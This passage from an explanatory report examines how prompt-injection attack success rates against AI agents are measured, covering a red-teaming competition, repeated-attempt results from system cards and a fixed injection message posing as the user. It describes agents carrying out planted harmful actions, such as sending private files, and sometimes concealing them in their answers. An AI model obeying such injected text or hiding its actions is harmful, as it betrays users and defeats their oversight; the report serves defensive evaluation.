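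The condition made a considerable difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those also passed the check on the answer. For Opus 4.5, about 24% of harmful actions passed the check, which implies that it carried out the action in roughly 2% of attempts. Counting only actions would therefore have roughly doubled the reported success rate for Gemini and quadrupled it for Opus. It would also have hidden that when Opus carried out the action, its answer showed some sign of this about three-quarters of the time, which gives a user at least a chance to react.

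But a visible attack can do just as much damage, as when an assistant sends private files to a stranger and then reports having done so. The published rates count only harm that the agent's answer conceals, so they understate how often the agents did harm.

The condition also covers only the agent's answer, which is just one place where a user might notice an attack. The language model that judged the answers didn't see the attacker's text, so the planted email could be as strange as the attacker liked, even if a user who opened it might recognise the attack at once. The judging also left out the agent's reasoning and anything the user might notice afterwards, such as a missing file or a device switching on. No users took part in the judging, and the researchers chose the threshold of 7 from experience with earlier competitions, without tuning it on these data.

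Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers would often have to guess both. The test was narrower than real use in other ways, because participants couldn't build up an attack over several turns and the organisers asked companies to switch off their usual filters. Effort was uneven, since participants could choose which models and scenarios to attack.

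The success rate per attempt can make a model look safer than it is against a persistent attacker. Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, but participants still succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded at least once in all 37.

### What laboratories now report

Some developers now publish how attack success rates rise with repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic found no successful injection in 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

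If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 98% of attacks would have succeeded within 20 attempts. The actual success rate was only 78.6% after 200, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. An average for the first attempt doesn't show this difference or how the safeguards perform against someone who keeps trying.

Later models did better. On an indirect prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, which also ran the competition on concealed attacks, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, according to The Decoder. In 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. Anthropic later called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of this kind.

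Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Improvements on these tests are good evidence of progress against the attacks they cover, but Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

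Reflection published results from both kinds of test for Beam. In the first, every attack used the same message, which was written to look like it came from the user and told the agent to complete the attacker's task first. It succeeded 3.1% of the time in one set of scenarios and 3.6% in another. When the developers added a short instruction to ignore commands in outside material, the rates fell to 0.3% and zero. For several other models, the rates were at or close to zero even without the instruction.

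In the second test, Gray Swan's automated attacker could make up to 200 attempts per scenario and learn from the results. Single attempts rarely worked, but the attacker found at least one successful injection in most scenarios. The software and scenarios differed from those in the first test, and Gray Swan had trained the attacker on Claude models, so the figures don't show exactly how much adaptation helped the attacker. Reflection states that its low rates measure resistance to one fixed message, not to attackers who adapt.
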